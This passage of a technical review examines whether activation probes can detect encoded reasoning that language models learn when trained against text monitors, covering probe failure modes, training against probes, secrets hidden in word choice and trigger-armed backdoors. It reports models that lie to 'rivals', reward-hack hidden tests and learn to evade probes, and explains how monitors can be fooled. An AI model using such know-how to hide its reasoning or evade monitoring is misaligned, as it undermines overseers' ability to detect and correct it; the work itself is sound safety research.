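The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct decisions in one set of runs and adding a bonus for depending on the chain of thought in another. In both, probes still could not read the decision before the reasoning but could read it afterwards, at about the same layers as in the original model. This is only weak evidence of stability, because the training barely changed the model's behaviour. The method learns from differences in reward between several responses to the same prompt,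 and about 15 of every 16 groups of responses had no such differences. The reward also did not include a monitor that reads the text.

A change of format lowered the probes' accuracy more than reinforcement learning did. Probes trained on three-line summaries of conversations performed near chance on full conversations, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. A developer who tests a frozen probe before and after training should therefore keep the format of the prompts and responses fixed. Otherwise, the probe might fail because the format changed rather than because the model learned a new code. Training against a text monitor can itself change the format, for example by making responses shorter.

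Different information was also readable at different times. Mendi and Bent fitted probes for the kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. With five categories, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The probes were right 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end, so this information became harder to read as the decision became clearer. A monitor that reads only the end of a chain of thought could miss information that was easier to read at the start.

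Another weakness of late probes is that the model has already written its reasoning by then. When the model's written reason differed from the correct one, the probe at the end agreed with the written reason in 40% of cases and with the correct one in 20%. Before the reasoning, the probe did not favor the written reason in this way, so the late probe may just have been picking up the content of the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy found a similar pattern when their model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. The average probe score fell from 0.856 to 0.154, close to its level when both equations were wrong. The score followed the latest answer, with no sign that the model still remembered the first as correct.

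In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, the reasoning looked innocent, so a probe could not have relied on an open admission of cheating. It could still have responded to subtler patterns in the wording. A text classifier trained on the same reasoning would test this.

Mendi and Bent's results also suggest that, during training against a text monitor, the point at which probes can first read the decision to cheat could help show whether the model still needs its chain of thought. If it no longer does, the decision may become readable earlier, as it did in the model trained to answer immediately. If the model now reasons in a code that it needs, the decision should still appear late, after the model has worked through the coded steps. Researchers could test this by saving the model at intervals and fitting the same probes to each saved version at points before, during and after its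 reasoning.

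## If a probe fails on a trained model, is the meaning gone?

Suppose researchers fit a probe to the original coin model's activations to detect whether the coin shows heads. After training, the model writes "R" and "L", and the probe's AUROC drops to about 0.5. The model may no longer represent the coin's side. In the runs where "S" and "D" may only copy "same" and "different" from the prompt, for example, the model wouldn't need to represent the coin's side until the end. Alternatively, the model may still represent the coin's side, but along a different direction that the old probe doesn't read.

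Another possibility is that the probe learned to detect when the original model was about to write the word "Heads", rather than the side of the coin. It may have done so because heads always came with that word in the model's text. Such a probe would have nothing to detect in a model that never writes "Heads".

The low score looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Refitting the probe should help if the information has moved, but cannot help if the information is absent. If the probe measured the wrong thing, the researchers need to train it on different examples.

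### Two labels that agree on every training example

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu built a game in which a probe can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt reassigns which letter stands for which value on each trial.

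| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter, if L means 0 and K means 1 | K | L |

Suppose we fit a probe for the true bit using only trials with allies. On these trials the prescribed answer always equals the true bit, so a probe for the prescribed answer would be fitted to the same activations and labels and would have the same weights. We therefore can't determine from ally trials which of the two the probe measures, however well it does on new ones.

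On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model and layer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. On those trials, the final-layer probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit across three training runs. Its scores still contain information about the bit, because they rank the trials almost perfectly backwards. The same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who called it a truth probe might miss this and conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

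A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and whether the user is a rival. As with the message split between two bits, a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from its two inputs alone, so the activations must also have held other information about the true bit.

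The probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read the bit from layer 4 onwards. The probe fitted only on ally trials also worked in the middle layers, and its ranking reversed only in the later layers, presumably because the activations there depend more on the answer the model is about to give.

The comparison is uneven because the second probe was trained on about 700 examples, including labelled lies, and the first on about 350 with no labelled lies. It shows that a linear probe can still read the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from making the two labels disagree.

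A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may have read a copy carried forward from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. Jayabahu tried a version where the model has to infer the bit. For example, one prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so with reinforcement learning failed.

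Even when a probe can read a bit, the model may not use it. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The same intervention had more effect on a trained Qwen model, but only at a higher strength.

The coin probe could have the same problem. If further training led the model to swap "Heads" and "Tails", a probe that read the next word would score near 0 for the coin's side, just as in the game. If the model instead used new symbols such as "R" and "L", the two AUROCs need not add up to one, because neither old word would appear. A score near 0.5 then seems more likely. That score is harder to interpret than 0.006 because it doesn't prove that any information remains.

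It is unclear how many published probe failures result from ambiguous labels. Jayabahu cites a study in which deception probes averaged 0.376 outside their training domain after ordinary reinforcement learning, but doesn't claim that ambiguous labels explain the result.

### When frozen and refitted probes disagree

If a frozen probe fails, refitting it can also fail even though the information is present. Jayabahu produced an example without training the model. He gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, fitted a probe on ally trials under one version, and kept it frozen for the other fourteen. For comparison, he refitted the probe on ally trials under each of the fourteen.

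| Probe | AUROC for the true bit on rival trials, 14 versions | One version: accuracy on new ally trials | The same version: AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.875–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Refitted | 0.080–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.080 |

The model's weights were the same throughout, and the last column compares the two probes on the same trials. Both probes had made no errors on the same test of ally trials. Many directions can separate the ally trials perfectly, and a change of wording can affect which one the fitting procedure finds. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes might have concluded that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

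A refitted probe is sometimes more informative than a frozen one. Jayabahu also fitted a probe on both kinds of trial when the prompt stated the bit, then applied it unchanged when the model had to infer the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, this probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

A refitted probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone. To compare a model before and after training, researchers need scores from both a frozen probe and a refitted one. A change in the refitted probe's score might come from the new fit rather than the new model, and researchers can't tell from a frozen probe's score alone whether refitting would have restored it.

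*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares two probes during reinforcement learning on code, one fitted on the original model and then frozen, the other refitted at each stage. Each test prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and asks for one name's task. The probes predict that task from the activations at the end of the prompt. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell only to 0.792.

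Refitting the probe recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this doesn't show that half of the information had moved and the other half was gone. The refitted probe may have missed information that a better fit or another layer would have revealed. The experiment also didn't involve a text monitor or a learned code, and the prompt stated the information the probe was meant to detect.

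In their paper, probes on a box-tracking task identified the starting state declared in the prompt with an accuracy of 0.54–0.87, but the current state with only 0.00–0.29. A probe on the coin model could likewise appear to track the coin's current side when it was reading the first flip. A test would need examples in which the first side and the current side differ.

### Moved or erased?

There is a way to look for moved information without giving the probe any new labels. Researchers run the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fit a map between the activations:

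h_old ≈ A·h_new + c,

where A is a matrix and c a constant vector. They then apply the old probe to A·h_new + c. Because the map never sees the labels, it can't pick up a new cue for the property the probe is meant to detect.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used this method on models that were still training. Within 1,500 further steps, the old probes' performance fell to near chance. The map restored it in all nine cases, so the information was still there but had moved. When A could rotate the activations but not stretch them, it recovered about half of the lost performance.

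Dingeto also produced a case where the information was actually lost. One training objective pushed a model's activations towards a reconstruction made from a written description of them, and details missing from the description tended to disappear. Even newly fitted probes lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. Normal performance on text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still holds every fact a probe could once read.

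When a model has learned a code, the choice of text for fitting the map matters. The old model may not understand coded text, so its activations on that text may lack the meaning the probe is supposed to find, and a map fitted on such pairs could learn to discard that meaning. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the map on ordinary text and then applying it to the coded text. If the old probe then works, the model probably represents the meaning much as it did before. If it fails, the model may represent the meaning differently in coded text, and only a probe fitted on coded examples could find it.

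Activations can also shift substantially without breaking a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the original set of prompts and 0.053 on another.

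Geometry explains part of this. If the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the two groups, which is 87% for 30°. The probes on the models that had learned from a stronger one kept even more, 88–98%. Tsatsos could not test reinforcement learning because the available models had hardly changed from their bases. For an average prompt, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. Training long enough for a model to develop a code might move the activations much further.

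Researchers should also check layers other than the one they usually probe before concluding that information is absent. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits separate probes to the input and to the output of every layer, and reports the best result, so a representation left intact at any layer would show up. This method would still miss information at a different token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

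### Probes that detect the type of prompt

A probe trained on prompted behaviour may fail on a trained model only because the prompt is different. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a clear case of a probe that responds to the instruction. He asked Gemma 3 models factual questions with a system prompt telling them either to be honest or to answer falsely, and fitted probes to tell the two conditions apart.

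The models didn't always comply. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, they may well have given the correct answer anyway. Kumar scored these separately from the successful lies:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it gave the right answer despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.998 |

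A probe that detects lies should have done much worse on the correct answers. This one evidently responded to the model's state under a deceptive instruction, whether or not the model then lied. That state could include an intention to lie, as Kumar notes, but it could also reflect little more than the prompt.

The encoding probe in *MIRAGE* did better in a similar test, rarely flagging a model that refused to encode. But neither test included a model that behaved the same way without an instruction. If a probe for the instruction failed on the coin model, the missing instruction would be enough to explain why, so the result would not be evidence about what "R" means to the model.

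The same study also shows how easily one can mistake a probe's narrow training for missing information. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight different styles, such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe fell to an average AUROC of 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the probe's training data raised its AUROC to 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the original training data was too narrow.

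The figures support only a weaker conclusion. The second experiment also read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at the new layer a probe trained without any extra styles scored 0.921 on the same four, so most of the recovery may have come from the change of layer. Either way, the drop to 0.485 did not mean that the model had stopped representing whatever the probe detects.

### A small fall in AUROC can halve the alarms

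A probe can also fail as an alarm while its AUROC still looks healthy. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a probe's scores on ordinary text follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on prompted codes have the same spread and a mean of 3, and its scores on a code learned in training have a mean of 2. A developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives 1% false alarms. Writing μ for the mean score on coded text and Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value,

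recall = Φ(μ − 2.33) and AUROC = Φ(μ / √2).

| Invented case | Mean, ordinary text | Mean, coded text | AUROC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted code | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Learned code, weaker signal | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1% |
| Learned code, every score one point lower | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 37% | 0.04% |

With the weaker signal, AUROC falls by only 0.06, but the probe misses most of the coded text. Lowering the threshold enough to restore 75% recall would raise false alarms to about 9%. Recall is just as poor in the last row, but there the developer can restore 75% recall with 1% false alarms by lowering the threshold to 1.33. AUROC stays the same in that row because every score shifts by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

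The 30° rotation would matter here too. If it reduced the mean for coded text from 3 to 2.6, AUROC would fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, but recall would drop from 75% to about 61%.

A real probe can catch fewer cases at low false-alarm rates than these curves predict. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Normal curves with equal spread and the same AUROC would give about 79% and 71%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and detections per run.

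### Repairing a probe with a few examples

If somebody notices a learned code, a developer might collect a few samples and retrain the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train probes with few positive examples and many negative ones. They tested probes for spam emails and for dishonest answers given under pressure, using 1 to 10 positive examples in the hardest cases.

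Keeping all the negatives worked better than discarding most of them to make the two classes equal in size. For the five best types of probe, it raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 points on dishonesty. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to new kinds of data. When the researchers tested the email probes on text messages, keeping all the negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points.

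They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way improved recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 reduced performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails.

These results are encouraging for repairing a failed probe, but spam is a familiar concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim removed the emails that the model misclassified, so the probe only had to find a distinction the model could already make. The model may not make such a distinction for a code it treats as ordinary vocabulary. They also warn that synthetic data may lack variety when the generating model can barely produce the behaviour. This problem is worse for an invented code, because an outside model can't write new examples of a code that nobody has worked out.

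Suitable negative examples may be harder to find than positive ones. Once someone has noticed the coin code, they can run the model again and collect as many examples of it as they like. The negatives should come from the same trained model doing the same task in plain words, but a model that always uses its code won't produce any. If the developer used ordinary chat instead, the probe might learn to recognise coin problems rather than the code.

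The developer also needs to keep some samples for testing, because with ten positives, 1,750 negatives and activation vectors of several thousand entries, a linear probe can almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. A small test set gives only a rough estimate of recall. A probe with a true recall of 74% would still catch ten out of ten positives about 5% of the time.

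Even a successfully retrained probe would cover only the code in its training samples. The coin runs ended up with different letters, so a probe retrained on "R" and "L" might miss "P" and "D" in the next run. A developer could check for this by fitting the probe on codes from several runs and testing it on a run left out of the fitting, much as *MIRAGE* left out one encoding at a time.

### Controls for comparing prompted, taught and invented codes

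Published results on prompted, taught and invented codes come from different models, tasks and encodings. If a probe did well on hexadecimal and badly on the coin code, we couldn't tell whether the code's origin caused the difference.

To isolate the effect of a code's origin, researchers could let a model invent a code through reinforcement learning and save its transcripts. They could then teach the same code to a fresh copy of the original model by fine-tuning it on those transcripts, and give another unmodified copy the rules or some worked examples in its prompt. All three models would write similar text about the same hidden values.

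1. Collect ordinary text from every version of the model, on the same tasks if possible. Include a model trained with the same task reward but no penalty on its words, so that the effects of the code can be told apart from those of reinforcement learning in general.

2. Vary the instruction separately from the behaviour. The prompted model needs trials in which it receives the rules but doesn't use them, and the trained models need trials with and without the rules. Unrelated instructions help too. Natarajan and colleagues included seven pairs of prompts about behaviours that weren't deceptive, alongside those for different kinds of deception.

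3. Choose examples in which the possible labels disagree. On the coin task, these include the current side, the first side, the latest flip and the letter the model is about to write. A probe that follows the current side should keep doing so when all the others point elsewhere.

4. Check the frozen probe on new data before applying it to a trained model. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), probes for whether a model treats a statement as true first had to work on datasets left out of their training. They scored 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B. Without such a check, a later failure might have nothing to do with the new training.

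5. Report the frozen probe, the frozen probe with a label-free map, and a refitted probe on the same test examples. Fit probes at every layer, but choose the layer on separate data, since picking the best of 80 test scores would flatter the result.

6. Test transfer in both directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this for lies, training one probe on instructed deception and another on spontaneous deception and testing each on the other. A probe fitted on an invented code might work on prompted codes even if the reverse fails.

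7. Give recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, once with the original threshold and once with a threshold reset on the trained model's ordinary text. Repeat the reinforcement learning several times and report each run, because a single average could hide a run in which the probe missed everything.

8. Give the same examples to a text-only reader, and use error injection to check that the model depends on what it writes. If a taught model turned out to ignore its own symbols while the model that invented them relied on them, the two would differ in more than where their code came from.

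## What changes when training also acts on the activations?

A penalty on the text can damage a probe, but only as a side effect. A developer can also give the probe a part in training. If y is the text and q(h) is the probe's score for the activations h, the reward might be

r = r_task(y) − λ·q(h),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two models that write the same text can now get different rewards. Training can favour a model that stops misbehaving, but it can also favour one that misbehaves exactly as before with activations that score lower.

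A probe can affect which models developers keep even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose developers train several models, run a probe on each and release one that raises no alarm. They reject the models that the probe flags, but they may release a misbehaving model that it misses. OpenAI runs probes during reinforcement learning, and these would have a similar effect if alarms led the company to abandon or restart runs.

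### A probe as the training signal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests direct pressure in a strong form. The probe's score z, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property, is the only signal for better behaviour. For a linear probe, the training loss at each token is

max(0, 1 + z),

which reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. The researchers adjust the model's weights to lower this loss directly, by tracing how each weight affects the activations. A second term keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's.

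They applied this to two models that complied with harmful requests. With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but a standard harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B scored 0.09 on another set of harmful requests, and 0.76 after the researchers removed its refusals. When they kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful compliance fell substantially. In another model, training with one updated linear probe raised the honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and training with several raised it to 0.75.

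The harmfulness results show that the probe did not specify what a good response looks like. At most 1% of responses were explicit refusals, and many were broken text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

New linear probes fitted after training scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to their scores on the original models. The paper presents this as evidence against a blanket ban on training with interpretability tools, a practice critics call "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026) also defends such research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, and sees no imminent risk because using the method in frontier training would be very laborious.

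However, the main test of the new probes used labelled responses that came from existing datasets rather than from the trained models. This test shows that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they read it. A probe might be worse at detecting any misbehaviour that remains in a model's own writing.

A probe can also shape training through the text alone. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a 1-billion-parameter model write five responses to each toxic comment. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of the five, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The probe determines which texts to favour, but the training formula contains only the probabilities of texts. For comparison, they also used a text classifier to pick the responses. The held-out probes in the table were not used in training.

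| What chose the responses | Toxic responses afterwards | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity started at 23%, so all three methods reduced it. Surprisingly, the probes did worst after training that used only the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, but their formula doesn't directly reward keeping them, and they ran each condition only once. The refitted probes also did worse than the held-out ones after training with the text classifier, so the score of 0.770 may reflect a poor fit more than lost information.

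### A score near zero

If a probe's score falls during training, the behaviour may have stopped or the probe may have failed. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, report a probe that never worked during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test, with a penalty based on an activation probe for cheating. The probe had an AUROC of 0.775 on earlier solutions.

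During training, the probe's score was about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step. In all three runs, 95–97% of the final responses passed the visible test but failed hidden ones. The score was low because the training software read the probe at the wrong position, not because the model had learned to evade it. The researchers had validated the probe at the end of the program, but the software read it after an added question about truthfulness and the answer "Yes", where the score was always close to zero. Scoring a few known examples of cheating at that position would have exposed the fault immediately.

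Zhou and Tao also tested two penalties that estimate how early in its reasoning the model settles on its final answer, without using activations. The median score was zero at the end of all six runs with these penalties. Only the hidden tests distinguished the three runs in which 9–16% of responses cheated from the three in which 88–94% did.

A developer worried about learned codes would need a similar check that doesn't depend on the probe. Error injection can show whether the model still depends on particular symbols, but someone first has to suspect which ones. Task success can't serve as the check, because the coin model can succeed in plain words or in code.

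### A secret in five models

None of these experiments involved a code. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) returns to the taught code, in which a model hides a secret from its prompt in its choice of words. The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 8 or 14 billion parameters to hide four characters, written as 32 bits, in 32 tokens of fluent text. Each character could be any of 95, which gives about 81 million possible secrets. The models transmitted 37.5–61.5% of new secrets without an error.

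As in the earlier work on this code, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict the secret and compared each fine-tuned model with its original, but they also added a small two-layer probe. They counted a fine-tuned model as detected only if a probe predicted the secret better than the original model's normal range at every layer they tracked. The linear probe missed Qwen3-14B and the two-layer probe missed Llama-3.1-8B, but each model was detected by at least one probe.

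The researchers set the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on the original models, so we can't tell from that rate how often a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose would raise an alarm. Using two probes also creates two chances for a false alarm.

Further training made the secret unreadable to both probes in all five models, but 58–79% of secrets could still be fully recovered from the text. The probe result depends on a strict detection rule, under which a model counts as undetected if even one tracked layer looks normal. A rule that required only some of those layers to look abnormal might have detected more, but with more false alarms.

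### Why a fixed template exposes the secret again

A model that hides its secret from probes must still write text that reveals the secret to someone with the key. But the part of its activations that represents the content must look as it would in the original model, whatever the secret is, so this part cannot carry the secret by itself.

Westphal and colleagues argue that the secret must then depend on how the prompt is worded. The same request can be worded in many ways, and each wording leaves some trace in the activations. The secret can be readable from this trace and the content part together but not from either alone, like the message split by exclusive-or.

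In a simplified case, the secret s is one bit, n is 0 if the prompt says "help" and 1 if it says "assist", and the content part holds t = s XOR n. If both wordings are equally common, t is 1 half of the time whatever s is, so t alone reveals nothing about s. If every prompt uses the same wording, a linear probe can read s from t, because t always equals s (for "help") or always equals its opposite (for "assist").

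The paper proves a general version. Let H(S | C) be the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, for someone who knows the content. Let η be the most variation that free wording can still contribute, and δ the part of the secret that the text fails to convey. The content part must then carry at least

H(S | C) − η − δ

bits about the secret. Four characters drawn evenly from 95 hold about 26.3 bits. If wording contributed 10 bits and the text lost 2, at least 14.3 bits would have to appear in the content part. With 30 bits of free wording, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

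To reduce variation in wording, the researchers wrote prompts of the form "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and changed only the topic. Starting with batches of 2,000 varied prompts, they replaced 250 at a time with these template prompts. The secret became easier to read as the share of template prompts rose, and both probes again distinguished all five models from their originals. The models still transmitted secrets accurately on these prompts.

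The proof needs strong assumptions. The secret must be independent of the rest of the prompt, and the activations must divide into a content part and a part that depends only on wording. Concealment must be perfect, meaning that the content part matches the original model's exactly. The researchers acknowledge that real activations retain traces of the whole prompt, and assume that these are too faint to detect. The bound allows any decoder, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear or two-layer probe can read the secret. The evidence that such probes can read it comes from the experiment.

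The experiment's result may have a simpler explanation. The template prompts presumably looked unlike those in the further training, and the concealment may not have carried over to an unfamiliar format. Researchers could test this with prompts that are equally unfamiliar but freely worded. If detection also returned on those prompts, unfamiliarity would explain the result at least as well as the lack of free wording.

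A defender doesn't need to know the code to use this method, but does need several other things:

- the original model's weights, for comparison
- control over the prompts, including the secrets in them
- a good guess at the kind of information the model leaks, because the probe needs something to predict
- a template on which the model still sends its message

The comparison with the original model works because that model is unlikely to carry a secret from the prompt into an unrelated answer. It would be less useful for the coin model, because the original model also tracks the coin's side when it reasons in plain words. Finding the coin's side in both models would not show which one had learned a code.

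### Keeping some probes in reserve

Using a test to filter finished models need not ruin the test the way training on it can. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the example of a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

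If developers penalise failure during training, the post's author expects training to make that small change, leaving about 10% of the passing models aligned. If they instead leave the test out of training, discard any model that fails and try another method, the aligned share of passing models is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Half of the passing models are misaligned, and developers can't use the same test to tell which ones.

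A probe kept out of both training and selection can still help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the share of aligned models rises from 50% to 90% among those that pass it. Requiring a pass before release would raise the average number of training runs to about 11.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training methods come from the same community and rely on similar ideas, so they are not independent attempts, and each failure should also lower confidence in the methods that remain. The post argues that developers should use failures to learn which methods to drop, instead of repeatedly trying methods from the same list.

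It also argues that training on the test can sometimes give a better result. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

Training on the test may reduce the fraction in brackets to 1, in which case a pass is no evidence that a model is aligned. But if training also raised the share of aligned models to 60%, developers would do better than the 50% they get from filtering. Behaviour did improve in the experiments with continuously updated probes, which makes such a gain more plausible. The experiments don't show that the gain would outweigh the loss of a reliable test for hidden codes.

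Developers could therefore use some probes in training or selection and reserve others for a final audit. This assumes that the reserved probes make different mistakes from the others, which is hard to ensure. Probes fitted to the same examples are likely to share mistakes, and a different architecture may not be enough, since the linear and two-layer probes in the five models stopped working at the same time. Separate training data, other layers and other ways of combining tokens should help. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models learned to evade probes that score single tokens when trained against them, while probes that pool over the whole text were harder to evade.

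Reserving a probe also leaves fewer labelled examples for the everyday monitor, which is a real drawback for an invented code. The reserved probe will probably need refitting as the model changes, which is safe as long as its scores don't influence training or the choice of model. If it then raises an alarm, the developer can investigate or abandon the model, but retraining until the alarm stops would make the probe another selection test.

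## Can a code with no English behind it be read?

Researchers can look for "heads" in the coin model because they know what the two sides of a coin are. Suppose a model trained to plan deliveries learns to write one symbol for "this van is nearly full, but a later stop will free some space". No English word means that, so the logit lens has no correct word to return, and researchers would have to think of the concept before they could fit a probe for it.

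The closest available experiments use models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. In a design called Coconut, the model feeds its final-layer vector from one position back in as the input at the next, where a word would normally go. After several such vectors, it returns to ordinary text and writes its answer, so a reader sees no reasoning.

The comparison with a written code is loose. A model writing in code must choose a token at each step, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector with hundreds of entries can hold much more, including several unfinished results at once. These models also learned from English reasoning, and no penalty pushed them away from it. Coconut's training starts with written steps and replaces them with vectors a few at a time, so there is English behind the vectors, much as there was behind the ROT-13 text.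 This training should make the vectors easier to read than an invented code, but their extra capacity could make them harder.

### Labels that come from behaviour

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) found a way to label a hidden state without decoding it. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on short social dilemmas with moral and immoral lines of reasoning. The training used two made-up trigger tokens. The arming trigger went with immoral reasoning, but the model acted on that reasoning only if the release trigger was also present.

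| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee calls the model armed if adding the release trigger would make its answer immoral. This definition depends only on what the model does, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the model's vectors mean.

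The model reasoned in six vectors, and Ramjee fitted a linear probe at each position to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could separate prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, where the answers look almost the same. The probes detected the arming trigger in 887 of 1,000 armed prompts at the first vector, 774 at the third and 563 at the sixth. At every position, they correctly identified 906 to 917 of the 1,000 prompts with no trigger.

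These counts give an accuracy of 74.0% at the sixth vector, but the paper's main results give 58.3%. The two figures are nearly equal at the first vector (89.7% and 89.4%), so the evidence is stronger for early detection than for the size of the decline.

Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it on the way to a moral answer. A simpler possibility is that the probe detects a trace of the arming trigger token, which appears in every positive example and no negative one, during both training and testing. That trace could well fade as the model gets further from the prompt. A second arming trigger would help settle this, because a probe that detects the immoral reasoning should still work when it is fitted with one trigger and tested with the other.

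The labels are also approximate. With both triggers present, about one answer in eight was still moral, so by Ramjee's definition some of the 1,000 "armed" cases weren't armed. An invented code also would not come with a release trigger, so an investigator would have to find some change to the prompt that makes the hidden state show in behaviour.

### Steps that a probe cannot find

A probe for an armed state gives one yes-or-no answer about the whole line of reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tried to read the individual steps. It used CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes. In the first mode, the model writes out its steps. In the second, it uses a fixed number of vectors instead and learns to match the first mode's activations just before the answer.

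The task was a chain of sums with a known value at every step:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value s₂ is 13, and the answer is the remainder of 66, which is 16. Liang and Pan looked for the intermediate values with linear probes and the logit lens.

| Updates after the first input | Divisor | Intermediate values they could read |
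|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | The only one |
| 3 | 50 | Both |
| 4 to 31 | 50 | The last one or two |
| Longer chains | A prime, such as 41 | None, and accuracy fell sharply |

Their explanation is that some updates destroy information. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so the model can discard most of the information about earlier inputs. With a prime divisor, every multiplication by a nonzero input can be undone, so all the earlier inputs still matter. The model apparently could not keep track of them in its few vectors.

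The missing values in the longer chains are harder to interpret. The model may have dropped them because it didn't need them, but it could also have grouped the arithmetic differently. Two updates in a row can be rewritten as

s₄ = (s₂·x₃ + 1)·x₄ + 1 = s₂·(x₃·x₄) + (x₄ + 1).

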